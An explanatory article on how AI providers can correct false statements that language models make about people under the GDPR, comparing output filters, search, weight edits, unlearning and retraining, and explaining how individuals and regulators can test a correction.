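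In the main European decision of 2026 on ChatGPT, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine in March that the Italian authority had imposed on OpenAI in 2024, mainly over the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and missing age checks. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes it as the only final enforcement decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. The court had not yet published its reasons when the article appeared, and the authority could still appeal. These cases have therefore produced no final ruling on whether blocking a false answer is enough or whether the provider must also change the model.

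### Is there a false belief to correct?

A provider first has to find out where the false answer came from. A birth date, for example, is a single attribute with a known correct value. If a model gives the same wrong date in every new conversation, it probably has the date stored in its weights. Such errors can come from training text, and Pesch points out that social media posts are full of false claims about people. But if the assistant took the date from a web page, changing the weights won't fix the problem.

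Holmen's case is less clear. noyb's complaint quotes one conversation, and according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen*, nobody has established how the story came about. The model might have generated a different story if he had asked again. If so, it had no stable false belief about a murder, and the fault was that it answered a question about someone it had almost no information about.

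Ferrando and colleagues found that Gemma 2 can invent facts about a person when it wrongly classifies the name as known. If ChatGPT works similarly, the right repair for Holmen would be to make it classify his name as unknown. ROME and MEMIT aren't designed for this because they replace one attribute with another.

Fine-tuning on documents that deny the murders could make things worse, since models can learn a false claim from documents that label it false. It would be safer to train the model to say it has no reliable information about Holmen, without mentioning any crime.

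### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What changes | Do related conclusions change? | What the person can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The output only | No | Whether the false answer still appears |
| Correct text supplied through search | The text the model reads | Often, while the text is in the prompt | Answers with search on and off |
| Weight edit or fine-tuning | The stored fact, or at least the answer | Often not after a single edit | Reworded and indirect questions |
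| Unlearning | How easily the model recalls the fact | Uncertain, and it supplies no correct fact | Reworded and indirect questions |
| Retraining on corrected data | Everything learned from that data | Probably, if the data caused the error | The same questions, plus the provider's records |

A filter is the quickest remedy, and it can stay in place when the provider replaces the model. But it only acts on words. Suppose a model falsely believes that Ada Keller was convicted of fraud. A filter that looks for her name in users' questions won't stop the model from naming her when a user asks who committed fraud at her firm, unless the filter also checks the answers. And if an employer uses the model to rank job applicants, which Pesch says companies already do, the model could mark Ada down without mentioning the conviction, so the filter would have nothing to block.

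Pesch nevertheless thinks filters may be adequate in some cases, partly because removing one person's data from a model can make other people's data easier to extract.

Search gives the model a correct text to reason from, and models usually draw conclusions more reliably from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into their weights. But they sometimes answer from their stored facts anyway. Search also helps little if nothing accurate about the person is online. For a private citizen like Holmen, there may be no page saying he committed no crime, because nobody would have a reason to write one.

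A weight edit suits Schrems's problem better than Holmen's because the provider knows the entity, the relation and the correct birth date. The provider would still have to test whether the model also gets his age right, since editing one fact often fails to change the model's answers about facts that follow from it. It would also have to repeat the edit and the tests for every new model.

Regulators and lawyers disagree about unlearning, which means making a model lose particular information without retraining it from scratch. Hamburg's regulator says the influence of training data can't be removed, while Pesch says removal is usually possible but laborious. They may be applying different standards, since making a model stop reproducing a fact is much easier than showing that no trace of it is left. Attempts to remove facts from the weights often leave them recoverable.

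*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on 200 famous people, with 13,131 prompts about what the model should forget and 11,379 about closely related knowledge it should keep. More than half of the prompts about what to forget are adversarial, such as questions asked in reverse or in another language. The unlearned models revealed more in response to fill-in-the-blank and adversarial prompts than to plain questions. A person who asks only "When was I born?" could therefore conclude too early that the information is gone. The benchmark also provides little evidence about people like Holmen, because it covers celebrities about whom models have learned a great deal.

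Retraining the model without the faulty text is the surest way to remove that text's influence, but also the most expensive. It may not correct a story the model made up, because there is no faulty text to remove. Objecting to the use of data for training usually happens too late to help. Hamburg's notice about Meta says that an objection affects only future training.

The documented remedies are mostly filters and search. OpenAI told Schrems that it could filter prompts. It also added web search to ChatGPT, though noyb's complaint doesn't suggest that OpenAI did so because of Holmen. The Cross-Border Data Forum reports that OpenAI introduced a way to opt out of training after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and that Meta adopted output filtering and removed identifying details from training data. None of these accounts describes a provider editing a model's weights or using unlearning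 to answer one person's request.

### How the person can check

Someone who has been promised a correction can repeat the original question in several new conversations, with search on and off if the product allows it. They should then change the wording, try another language, and describe themselves without giving their name. It also helps to ask questions whose answers depend on the corrected fact. Schrems, for example, could ask how old he is, or whether he is older than a well-known person of about his age.

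A wrong answer to any of these questions shows that the correction is incomplete. If all the answers are right, an outsider still can't tell whether the model's belief changed or a filter caught every question they thought of. A refusal doesn't show that the belief changed either, since a provider can block a name or train the model to decline.

The provider can ask the model the same questions before and after the correction, without filters or search, and compare the answers. Pesch argues that the GDPR's accountability principle puts the burden of proof on providers, and that authorities should demand test results from them instead of accepting assurances. For a corrected birth date, a provider could hand over a few hundred unfiltered answers about the date, the person's age and the order of events in their life.
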